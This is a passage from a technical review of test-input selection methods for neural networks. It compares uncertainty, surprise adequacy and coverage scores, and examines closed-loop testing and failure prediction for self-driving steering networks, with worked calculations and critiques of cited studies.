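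A complicated method should also beat a simple one. *DeepGD* compares its search for varied, uncertain images with random selection and with selection by one minus the maximum probability, so readers can see how much the search adds. Two networks with the same design can make different mistakes because of chance in training, so Weiss and Tonella repeated their experiments on 100 separately trained networks per dataset.

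A method can also score well by finding one fault many times, as with the 200 frames of the same half-hidden cyclist, so a comparison should count distinct faults as well as errors.

### How early the errors appear

The DuFP experiments rated each ranking by its average percentage of fault detection (APFD). If the pool has n images, the network is wrong on k of them, and those errors have ranks o₁ to o_k, then

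APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k) / (k · n) + 1 / (2n)

Suppose there are ten images and two errors. If the errors have ranks 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they have ranks 6 and 9, it is 1 − 15/20 + 1/20 = 0.30. A random order averages 0.50.

The worst possible value here is 0.10 and the best is 0.90, because two errors cannot both be first. These limits depend on how common errors are, so *DeepGini* rescales the APFD to give the best order a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, which would turn 0.85 into 0.94. Other papers report the original value, so readers need to know which version a paper reports.

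APFD can mislead a team with a small labelling budget, because it weights every part of the ranking equally. Suppose one method puts 100 of the roadside classifier's 500 errors in the first 200 images and spreads the other 400 evenly over the rest, for an APFD of 0.59. A second method puts all 500 errors in images 201 to 700. Its APFD is 0.955, but a team that can label only 200 images would find no errors with it. That team should compare methods by the number of errors found within its budget.

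### What the earlier studies found

*DeepGini* ranked 10,000 handwritten digits for a small network and reported a rescaled APFD of 0.984 when ranking by Gini score, compared with between 0.02 and 0.66 when ranking by coverage.

The lowest of those figures, 0.02 for top-k neuron coverage, probably has little to do with coverage. At most 86 images were enough to reach maximum coverage, and all the remaining images tied. Ordering the tied images randomly would give about 0.5, so the 0.02 must come from some other way of ordering them. Weiss and Tonella's own implementation of the measure scored 0.498 on digits, almost exactly chance.

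Ma, Papadakis and colleagues measured how strongly each score correlated with errors across eight pairs of dataset and network. On real images, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.36 for the maximum softmax probability and between −0.04 and 0.24 for neuron coverage. After they added adversarial images, the softmax correlation rose to between 0.64 and 0.78.

Part of that rise came from the errors that the adversarial images added, because the highest possible correlation depends on the share of images that the network gets wrong. When no two images have the same score, the usual version of this correlation (Kendall's) cannot exceed √(2p(1 − p)), where p is that share. The limit is 0.38 if the network is wrong on 8% of images and 0.71 if it is wrong on half. The softmax score was therefore closer to a perfect ranking on the real images than its correlation of 0.36 suggests.

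Weiss and Tonella added images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage. They avoided adversarial images because attacks leave the top classes nearly tied, which favours softmax scores. The table shows the APFD, as a percentage, for four of the 39 methods they compared.

| Test set | One minus maximum probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Distance-based surprise adequacy | Neuron coverage, most new coverage first |
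|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.2 | 97.4 | 92.5 | 43.8 |
| Digits, with corrupted images | 88.1 | 90.6 | 69.7 | 48.7 |
| Clothing | 86.4 | 83.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Clothing, with corrupted images | 72.3 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 45.8 |
| Small photographs | 70.8 | – | 61.2 | 48.9 |
| Small photographs, with corrupted images | 68.8 | – | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| Film reviews | 73.5 | 60.4 | 66.2 | 26.6 |
| Film reviews, with corrupted text | 68.9 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 30.8 |

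The four softmax scores (maximum probability, margin, entropy and Gini) were within 1.4 points of each other on every test set. Dropout, with 200 runs per input, did slightly better than softmax on the two corrupted image sets where it was available, and worse everywhere else. This form of neuron coverage did worse than chance throughout. Some other forms did better, and one reached 70.4% on corrupted digit images, but none in the published table beat the softmax scores on any test set.

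By 2022, someone testing a classifier had good reason to start with the softmax probabilities. Later methods such as DuFP, which also looks for unusual images, have improved on them only modestly outside adversarial data.

### Fifteen methods on the same pools

Zhang and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2026. They tested 15 selection methods on 13 networks and four kinds of data: handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps that might be malware, and Udacity driving images with recorded steering angles.

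Some pools contained only ordinary data. Others included corrupted or adversarial inputs, drew inputs from a different dataset or a later year, or changed how common each answer was. This gave 30 settings, 22 for classification and eight for steering. The researchers tested every method with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Ten methods applied to all 30 settings and five only to classification, for a total of 10 × 4 × 30 + 5 × 4 × 22 = 1,640 scenarios.

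The next table shows the average number of errors per test suite in the classification settings. The four budgets average 125 inputs, so no method could average more than 125 errors.

| Method | All 22 settings | Ordinary digits (3) | Digits with a shift (4) | Reviews and apps (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise adequacy | 105.1 | 61.2 | 103.8 | 114.3 |
| Gini score | 59.1 | 60.8 | 77.7 | 53.9 |
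| Random selection | 15.6 | 4.1 | 21.7 | 16.2 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

(The study's own overall averages are 24 errors for neuron coverage and 22 for random selection, but those include the steering networks, where neuron coverage did much better.)

The Gini score found almost four times as many errors as random selection, and neuron coverage found about half as many. Distance-based surprise adequacy was in the statistically best group in 21 of the 22 settings. It is the distance from a test input to the nearest training input of the predicted class, divided by the distance from that training input to the nearest training input of any other class.

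Surprise adequacy's large lead comes mostly from reviews and apps. On ordinary digits, it found 61.2 errors and the Gini score found 60.8, effectively a tie. Digits are the study's only image classification task, so they are the closest match to the roadside classifier, although much simpler than street scenes.

Reviews and apps each have only two classes, which limits how well an uncertainty score can find errors. The most uncertain input has a probability of 0.5 for each class. If the network is calibrated, it is right on half of such inputs, so even a perfect uncertainty ranking starts with a mixture of right and wrong answers. On one ordinary set of reviews, the Gini score found on average 62.75 errors in 125 inputs, almost exactly half.

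### Why the surprise result needs checking

On the same reviews, surprise adequacy found 118.75 errors in 125 inputs. A tester could therefore reverse the network's answers on the selected inputs and be right 95% of the time without labelling anything.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's success to finding inputs close to the boundary between classes. But a network should be wrong about half the time at such a boundary, not 95% of the time. The activations might contain information about the right answer that the last layer does not use. A programming mistake could also produce this pattern. If the program used an input's true class instead of its predicted class, misclassified inputs would tend to get very high scores, because they often lie far from training examples of their true class. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, and the code is public, so other researchers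 can check.

The result also seems to conflict with Weiss and Tonella's finding that surprise adequacy ranked errors worse than softmax on all eight test sets. The difference in measures could explain some of the conflict. In an extra experiment with 500 to 1,000 labels, surprise adequacy found an average of 610 errors among 750 reviews, from a pool of 25,000 reviews with about 3,100 errors. If the other 2,500 errors were in random order, the APFD would be only 58%, even though the first 3% of the ranking was excellent. Weiss and Tonella's figure of 66.2% for reviews therefore does not rule out a very good start to the ranking.

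It makes sense for a team with a classifier to try both scores on labelled images it already has. Surprise adequacy takes longer to compute, averaging about ten minutes for all the settings of one dataset, against under one minute for the Gini score. The difference is small compared with the time people need to label 200 street scenes, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as a trade-off.

### Errors and distinct faults

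Zhang and colleagues grouped the mispredicted inputs by extracting features with a separate network, compressing them and clustering inputs that lay close together.

To check that a cluster corresponded to a fault, the researchers retrained a network on 85% of the inputs in one cluster and tested it on the other 15% and on the other clusters. For steering, accuracy rose by an average of 87 percentage points on the held-out inputs from the same cluster and 19 points on the other clusters. The other three kinds of data showed a similar pattern. This is fairly good evidence that the clusters reflect different weaknesses, although the researchers tested only three clusters per dataset.

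In classification, surprise adequacy found an average of 10.2 clusters and the Gini score 6.9, compared with 2.7 for random selection and 2.2 for neuron coverage. But finding more errors did not always mean finding more faults. On the ordinary reviews described above, surprise adequacy found 118.75 errors in only 2.5 clusters, while random selection found 18 errors in 3.75 clusters. A method called DAT, which combines uncertain familiar inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones, found 31 errors in 7.5 clusters. A team that wants to know the different ways its network fails might therefore prefer DAT.

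However, some of the published cluster counts must be wrong. For one of the Android networks, random selection found an average of 0.25 errors but 4.25 clusters, which is impossible when every cluster consists of errors. Two of the review settings also list identical cluster counts for all 15 methods, although their error counts differ. The error counts are therefore a safer basis for comparing methods.

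### The reversal on steering networks

Neuron coverage was worse than random selection in classification but much better in steering. This table shows four of the ten methods that worked for steering. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy estimates how unlikely an input's activations are, given the training data, and does not need classes.

| Network and pool | Random | Neuron coverage | Band coverage | Likelihood-based surprise adequacy |
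|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, version 1 | 41.8 | 72.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| DAVE-2, version 2 | 38.7 | 56.1 | 38.9 | 72.0 |
| DAVE-2, version 3 | 34.9 | 29.4 | 53.2 | 38.4 |
| Epoch | 27.3 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 17.2 |
| Epoch, corrupted images added | 31.5 | 69.0 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| Epoch, adversarial images added | 56.4 | 122.0 | 100.5 | 53.9 |
| Epoch, more sharp turns | 47.6 | 61.5 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| Epoch, second driving dataset added | 28.3 | 61.2 | 31.1 | 28.3 |
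| Average | 38.3 | 66.1 | 52.2 | 45.3 |

Neuron coverage was in the best group in six of the eight settings. It also found more clusters than random selection, with an average of 11.9 compared with 7.5. Five of the eight settings use the same network, Epoch, so the result depends heavily on one network. On the third version of DAVE-2, neuron coverage did worse than random selection.

The numbers in the table are error counts averaged over 11 thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees. A frame that is wrong by 6 degrees exceeds the thresholds of 0, 2.5 and 5, so it adds 3/11 of an error. The figures reflect both how many frames a network got wrong and how wrong it was. Almost every frame counts as an error at a threshold of 0, but this does not explain the gap between the methods. Without that threshold, the averages would be about 30 for random selection and 60 for neuron coverage.

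Sharp turns might explain neuron coverage's lead over random selection. Most frames in the Udacity data show nearly straight driving, so a network has fewer turns to learn from and probably makes larger errors on them. If turns also activate more neurons, neuron coverage would favour them. In a pool with more sharp turns, neuron coverage's lead on the Epoch network fell from 30 errors to 14. This fits the explanation, but the study did not test it. Picking the frames with the largest predicted steering angles would be a useful extra baseline, and it requires no access to the network's neurons.

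The study provides reasonable evidence that neuron coverage can beat random selection on steering networks of this kind, but it does not show that coverage beats uncertainty-based selection. The Gini score and entropy do not work for steering, and the researchers did not test the variance of the predicted angle across dropout runs or an ensemble. Their advice to use neuron coverage for regression therefore applies only to the methods they tried.

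Other evidence is also inconclusive. Harel-Canada and colleagues found mostly weak or negative correlations between coverage and errors on DAVE-2, but they generated adversarial images instead of choosing from a pool. ORBIT compared dropout variance with random search, but the direction of the search is unclear. A direct test would rank the same steering frames by neuron coverage, dropout variance, ensemble variance and predicted angle, and compare all four with random selection.

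### Does finding more errors make retraining work better?

Zhang and colleagues also retrained each network on the selected inputs. In classification, inputs selected by band coverage raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and those selected by Gini score raised it by 3.6. Surprise adequacy, which found the most errors, was the worst method for retraining and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

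These averages depend heavily on adversarial digits, where random selection alone raised accuracy by 38 points. Gains elsewhere were mostly below ten points, and accuracy sometimes fell.

The researchers also put error-finding methods at a disadvantage by testing each retrained network on the inputs that the method had not selected. A method that finds many errors removes them from this test set and leaves fewer for retraining to fix. For example, the most accurate digit network was wrong on about 132 of 10,000 images. The Gini score selected 51 of those on average, which left an error rate of about 0.8%. Even if retraining had fixed every remaining error, accuracy would have risen by only about 0.8 points. Random selection removed only one error, and retraining then raised accuracy by 0.96 points.

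This does not explain why surprise adequacy did badly on reviews, where removing about 119 of 3,100 errors hardly changes the test set. On the ordinary reviews described earlier, retraining on its selections lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 for random selection. Retraining on a set that consists almost entirely of errors may distort what the network learns about the task.

Two other studies tested every method on the same held-out images. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues started with 10,000 training images and added 5,000 at a time. After three rounds on one network for small photographs, selecting images by dropout variance had raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the best coverage method. Those rounds used 15,000 new labels, far more than a budget of 200.

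Weiss and Tonella found smaller differences. On corrupted clothing images, retraining on a random selection raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%, and selecting by Gini score instead added another 1.3 points. On corrupted digit images, random selection added 1.8 points and the Gini score a further 0.9. Uncertain images were somewhat better for retraining, but most of the gain came from more labelled data of the right kind.

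### Estimating accuracy from a skewed sample

In Zhang and colleagues' classification settings, accuracy estimates based on the Gini score's selections were off by an average of 36 percentage points, and those based on surprise adequacy's selections by 73. Random selection was off by only 2, and none of the four existing methods designed to estimate accuracy beat it on average. For steering, where the study measured accuracy as one minus the root-mean-square error, neuron coverage was off by 20 points and random selection by 1.6.

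A team can still use the same labels to look for errors and estimate the error rate if it plans the sample in advance. Suppose it has 10,000 images and an improved classifier. It divides the images into the 1,000 most uncertain and the other 9,000, then labels 100 images chosen at random from each group.

| Group | Images | Labelled | Errors found | Error rate in sample | Estimated errors in group |
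|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 150 |
| All others | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 16 | 8% | 240 |

The raw share of errors is 16 in 200, or 8%. But half the labels came from a group that contains only a tenth of the images. To correct for this, the team weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the pool:

error rate = 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.4%

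The estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, slightly less than the 1.1 points for 200 images chosen at random from the whole pool. This sample found 16 errors, while the random one would find about five on average.

Most of the remaining doubt about the estimate comes from the large group. If the team had found no errors there, the estimate would be 1.5%, and with two errors it would be 3.3%. Moving more labels to that group would make the estimate a little more precise, but the team would find fewer errors. For example, with 57 labels in the uncertain group and 143 in the other, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points, and the team would expect to find about ten errors instead of 16.

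The correction works only if the team chooses images at random within each group. If it labelled the 100 most uncertain images instead, their error rate would probably be higher than that of the other 900, and the estimate would be too high. If it labelled nothing from the larger group, it could not estimate how many confident mistakes the classifier makes.

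## From a wrong prediction to a driving failure

The comparisons in the previous section used stored images, so a wrong steering angle had no effect on the next image. On the road, a wrong angle moves the car and changes what the camera records next. A *closed-loop test* includes this effect by letting the network steer a real or simulated vehicle. Closed-loop tests have revealed many failures that tests on stored images missed, and the network's uncertainty during a drive can often predict a failure a few seconds ahead.

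### How small errors add up

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a heading error of 1 degree drifts sideways at 20 × sin 1°, or about 0.35 m/s. If the error lasts a tenth of a second, the car drifts 3.5 cm, which hardly matters, but after three seconds it has drifted about 1 m and may leave its lane.

The direction of the errors matters too. If a network alternates between steering 2 degrees too far left and 2 degrees too far right, its average absolute error is 2 degrees, but the errors mostly cancel out. A network that always steers half a degree too far left has a smaller average absolute error, but it will take the car off the road unless it corrects its steering as the view changes.

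### What stored images miss

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured how often stored-image and closed-loop tests disagree. The study used three steering networks from the Udacity competition and 90 scenarios generated in a commercial simulator, with varying road, traffic and weather. In the stored-image test, the simulator drove the route and the network predicted a steering angle for each recorded image. A scenario failed if the average error was at least 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered, and a scenario failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

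| Network | Closed-loop failures | Of these, missed on stored images | Failures on stored images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

The stored-image test missed two thirds of the closed-loop failures. In one scenario, the prediction error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the car still strayed more than 1.5 m. The researchers attribute this to small errors accumulating over time.

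Their 2.5-degree limit probably contributed to the misses. They chose it as the error that would move a car at 30 km/h about a metre off course in 2.7 seconds. This is correct for a fixed heading error, since 8.3 m/s × sin 2.5° × 2.7 s is 0.98 m. But a steering error keeps turning the car, so the heading error grows. In a simple geometric model, a front-wheel error of 2.5 degrees moves a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase about 4 m off course in that time, and an error of 0.6 degrees is enough to move it 1 m.

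Lowering the limit to 0.6 degrees would not solve the problem, because all three networks would fail on Udacity's ordinary test images, where their average errors were 0.85 to 1.4 degrees. A harmless wobble and a steady pull to one side can also produce the same average absolute error.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which testing on stored images would be enough, because one closed-loop run could take 20 to 30 minutes. Their best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. They concluded that results on stored images could not reduce the closed-loop testing needed.

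### A replication that disagrees

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They had two main objections to the original design. The stored images came from a route that the simulator had driven well, so they did not show what the network saw as it drifted. Averaging over a whole scenario could also hide large errors just before the failure if they followed a long stretch of good driving.

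The new study ran the Autumn and Chauffeur networks on a small radio-controlled car and in a simulator modelled on it. The researchers examined only the last three seconds before each failure. They used the human driver's angle from the most similar training image as the correct angle for each frame. They compared 18 failed drives with 18 successful ones for each network in each setting.

| Setting | Network | Failures missed | False alarms | Agreement |
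|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulator | Chauffeur | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical car | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical car | Chauffeur | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

When the researchers averaged over whole drives instead, as in the original study, they missed 20 of the 36 failures in the simulator.

This is good evidence that prediction errors grow before a failure, but weaker evidence that a tester could find failures using stored images alone. The researchers took the crucial frames from drives that had already failed, so a tester who had not run those drives would not have them. Every failed drive also had artificially corrupted images, with effects such as fog or blur, while every successful drive had clean ones. The high agreement may therefore partly reflect larger errors on corrupted images, whether or not the car goes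 off the road. Including drives that the car completed despite corrupted images would have tested this.

Some of the false alarms arose because the network drove differently from the human. In one case it began a left turn a few frames earlier, which counted as a large error although the car stayed on the track.

A team can also use closed-loop drives to build faster tests. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between a driving system's modules during simulated drives, then used them to reconstruct the planning module's inputs. Tests of that module alone detected the same 658 collisions and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. This makes known failures easier to study, but the team still needs closed-loop tests to find them.

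### Uncertainty as an early warning

Grewal and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could predict failures during a drive. They used the steering network DAVE-2 in Udacity's simulator, at a constant 30 mph, and trained it only on sunny images. Their 265 failures came from three sets of drives:

- **Extreme conditions:** darkness, heavy rain, snow and fog, alone or in combination.
- **Moderate conditions:** milder rain, snow and fog.
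- **Faulty networks:** copies of DAVE-2 with planted faults, driving in sunny weather.

The uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted angle, either over dropout runs or across an ensemble. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded scores on ordinary sunny laps, took the highest score in each short window, and fitted a probability distribution to these values. They chose thresholds that about one sunny window in 1,000 would exceed for the ensembles, and about one in 100 for dropout. They then checked whether an alarm went off one, two or three seconds before each failure.

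In the table, "found" is the percentage of failures that the method predicted, and "correct" is the percentage of alarms that were right. Both are averages over the three warning times. The last two rows are earlier methods: SelfOracle, which measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the network's attention.

| Method | Extreme: found | Extreme: correct | Moderate: found | Moderate: correct | Faulty: found | Faulty: correct |
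|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96 | 22 | 83 | 26 | 95 | 63 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 | 42 | 89 | 91 | 92 | 100 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 | 42 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 100 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| SelfOracle | 95 | 72 | 84 | 44 | 57 | 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 | 19 | 75 | 12 | 95 | 43 |

Dropout found almost as many failures as the ensembles but gave far more false alarms. It was also slower, taking 13.6 milliseconds per image with 32 runs, compared with 2.5 for an ensemble of five. Raising the number of runs to 128 did not improve the results.

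Warnings were less reliable the further ahead they came. Averaged over the three sets of drives, the ensemble of five found every failure one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. In moderate weather, it found only 70% three seconds ahead. A car at 30 mph travels about 40 m in three seconds, and Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found this enough to avoid a failure.

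The abstract states that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, but in extreme conditions this was true only of the ensemble of 50. With five or ten networks, 58% of the alarms in that set were false. The study's headline measure, the F₃ score, partly hides this because it gives much more weight to finding failures than to avoiding false alarms:

F₃ = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

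P is the share of alarms that are correct, and R is the share of failures found. When P is 0.42 and R is 1, the score is still about 0.88.

False alarms would probably make up a larger share of all alarms in ordinary driving, where failures are much rarer than in these tests. An hour contains 3,600 one-second windows, so if one normal window in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, there would be about 3.6 false alarms an hour. This might be acceptable if the car only slowed slightly at each alarm, but not if it stopped or asked a human to take over.

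It is also unclear how early the warnings were. Grewal and colleagues reused recorded drives from an earlier study but retrained the networks that supplied the uncertainty scores, so the scores probably came from different copies of DAVE-2 than the one steering. This matters most when the steering network is faulty. A healthy ensemble is unlikely to give high uncertainty scores on a sunny road until the faulty network has steered the car into an unusual position. Some of the warnings may therefore have detected a drift that had already begun.

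### When the warnings break down

Uncertainty can predict failures only if the network is unsure when it drives badly and sure when it drives well. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, deliberately generated cases that break this pattern, where the network was either uncertain but correct or certain but wrong. They tested dropout predictors with three settings on seven simulations.

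The predictors did well on the original tests and significantly worse on the new ones. Cases in which the network was uncertain but correct lowered the F₃ score by 18 points out of 100. This is a large drop because such cases cause false alarms, which have little weight in F₃. For example, a predictor that finds 92% of failures and has 37% of its alarms correct, roughly the averages for dropout in Grewal and colleagues' study, has an F₃ score of about 80. If it found the same share of failures, its score would fall by 18 points only if the share of correct alarms dropped to about 16%.

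The generated cases show that these predictors can fail, but not how often they would fail on ordinary roads. The study tested only dropout, so it does not show whether an ensemble would do better.

### From a simulated car to a physical one

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues measured dropout uncertainty on the same kind of small car and in its simulated twin. They trained separate copies of DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch for the two settings. On ordinary laps, the distributions of predicted steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the settings, but the cars took different paths, and uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car. Comparing steering angles alone would have missed the difference in driving.

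The researchers then corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five severity levels. With three networks, this gave 285 tests, which they ran once in each setting.

| Outcome with corrupted images | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the lap on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track and recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

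Adversarial images showed the opposite pattern, causing failures in 32 of 36 simulator tests but only 22 of 36 tests on the physical car. Tests run only in simulation may therefore underestimate the danger from ordinary image problems and overestimate that from adversarial attacks.

Uncertainty in the simulator was still useful for deciding which tests to repeat on the physical car. The physical car failed 25 of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. The researchers considered repeating only the tests with uncertainty above the median, which would have caught 21 of the 25 failures in 42 physical tests. Picking 42 tests at random would have caught about 12.

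The paper reports that just 5% of failures were missed, but this divides the four missed failures by all 86 tests. The correct share is four of the 25 failures, or 16%. The estimated saving of about 13 hours also looks wrong, since skipping 44 tests at the stated five minutes each saves 3.7 hours.

This is fairly good evidence that a tester can use simulated uncertainty to rank physical tests, though most of it comes from one network, DAVE-2, which was involved in 16 of the 25 failures. An alarm threshold copied from the simulator to a real car would probably cause more false alarms, because uncertainty was higher on the physical car even during normal driving. The car drove at walking pace on an 11 m track without traffic, so these differences may be larger or smaller for a full-sized car.

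### The uncertainty of a surrogate model

Some scenario searches use the uncertainty of a *surrogate model* rather than the driving network's uncertainty about the images it receives. Simulating every combination of speed, weather and traffic would take too long, so the tester trains the surrogate to predict the outcome from the scenario's settings. The surrogate's predictions are uncertain for scenarios unlike those the tester has already run.

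Suppose a surrogate predicts how close a car will come to a pedestrian. For one scenario it predicts 2 m, give or take 0.2 m, and for another 3 m, give or take 3 m. The second scenario is safer on average, but a collision is much more plausible in it, so the tester may want to simulate it next. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella's replication cites a similar 2018 method by Mullins and colleagues, which uses Gaussian processes, models that give an uncertainty with each prediction, to guide the search towards unexplored scenarios.

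The surrogate's uncertainty can be high when the driving network's is low, and vice versa. If the tester has already simulated a foggy bend 50 times and the car always left the road, the surrogate will have low uncertainty about the outcome, even if the driving network's uncertainty is high on every frame. On a type of junction that the tester has never simulated, the surrogate's uncertainty will be high, but the driving network's may be low. *Mind the Gap!* selects physical tests by dropout variance, so it relies on the driving network's uncertainty. The term "uncertainty-guided" scenario search may refer to either kind.

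### What companies use to choose driving tests

Published accounts of scenario-based testing give little attention to network uncertainty. In the carmaker review by Song and colleagues, none of the 17 summaries of testing techniques mentions using the driving network's uncertainty to guide the search. One of the techniques, AutoFuzz, trains a separate neural network as a surrogate during the search and uses its predictions of violations, not its uncertainty, to pick scenarios likely to cause new traffic violations.

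Practitioners at the carmaker found AutoFuzz promising but could not easily adopt it, because many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives that their tools could not freely change. A search guided by network uncertainty would face the same problem if it needed to move vehicles or alter the road.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The measures the experts described included collisions, scenario coverage, success rates, accuracy, human interventions and comfort, but not network uncertainty. Nine interviews do not rule out its use in industry, but they suggest that uncertainty is not a standard criterion.

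One of the interviewed experts explained that a network can behave differently after engineers compress and convert it to run on a car's computer. A team would therefore need to check its uncertainty scores on the converted network as well as the original. Other experts said that lighting, shadows and sensor effects are hard to simulate faithfully. A perception network might be unsure about a simulated scene because of how the simulator draws it, even if the real scene would be easy.

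These companies could still use uncertainty within their existing process. Nearly all the experts described moving from simulation towards tests with real hardware and vehicles, which cost more and take longer. A team could take the scenarios that its car passes in simulation, rank them by uncertainty, and run the most uncertain ones first on a test track. As with images, it should also include a few low-uncertainty scenarios chosen at random.
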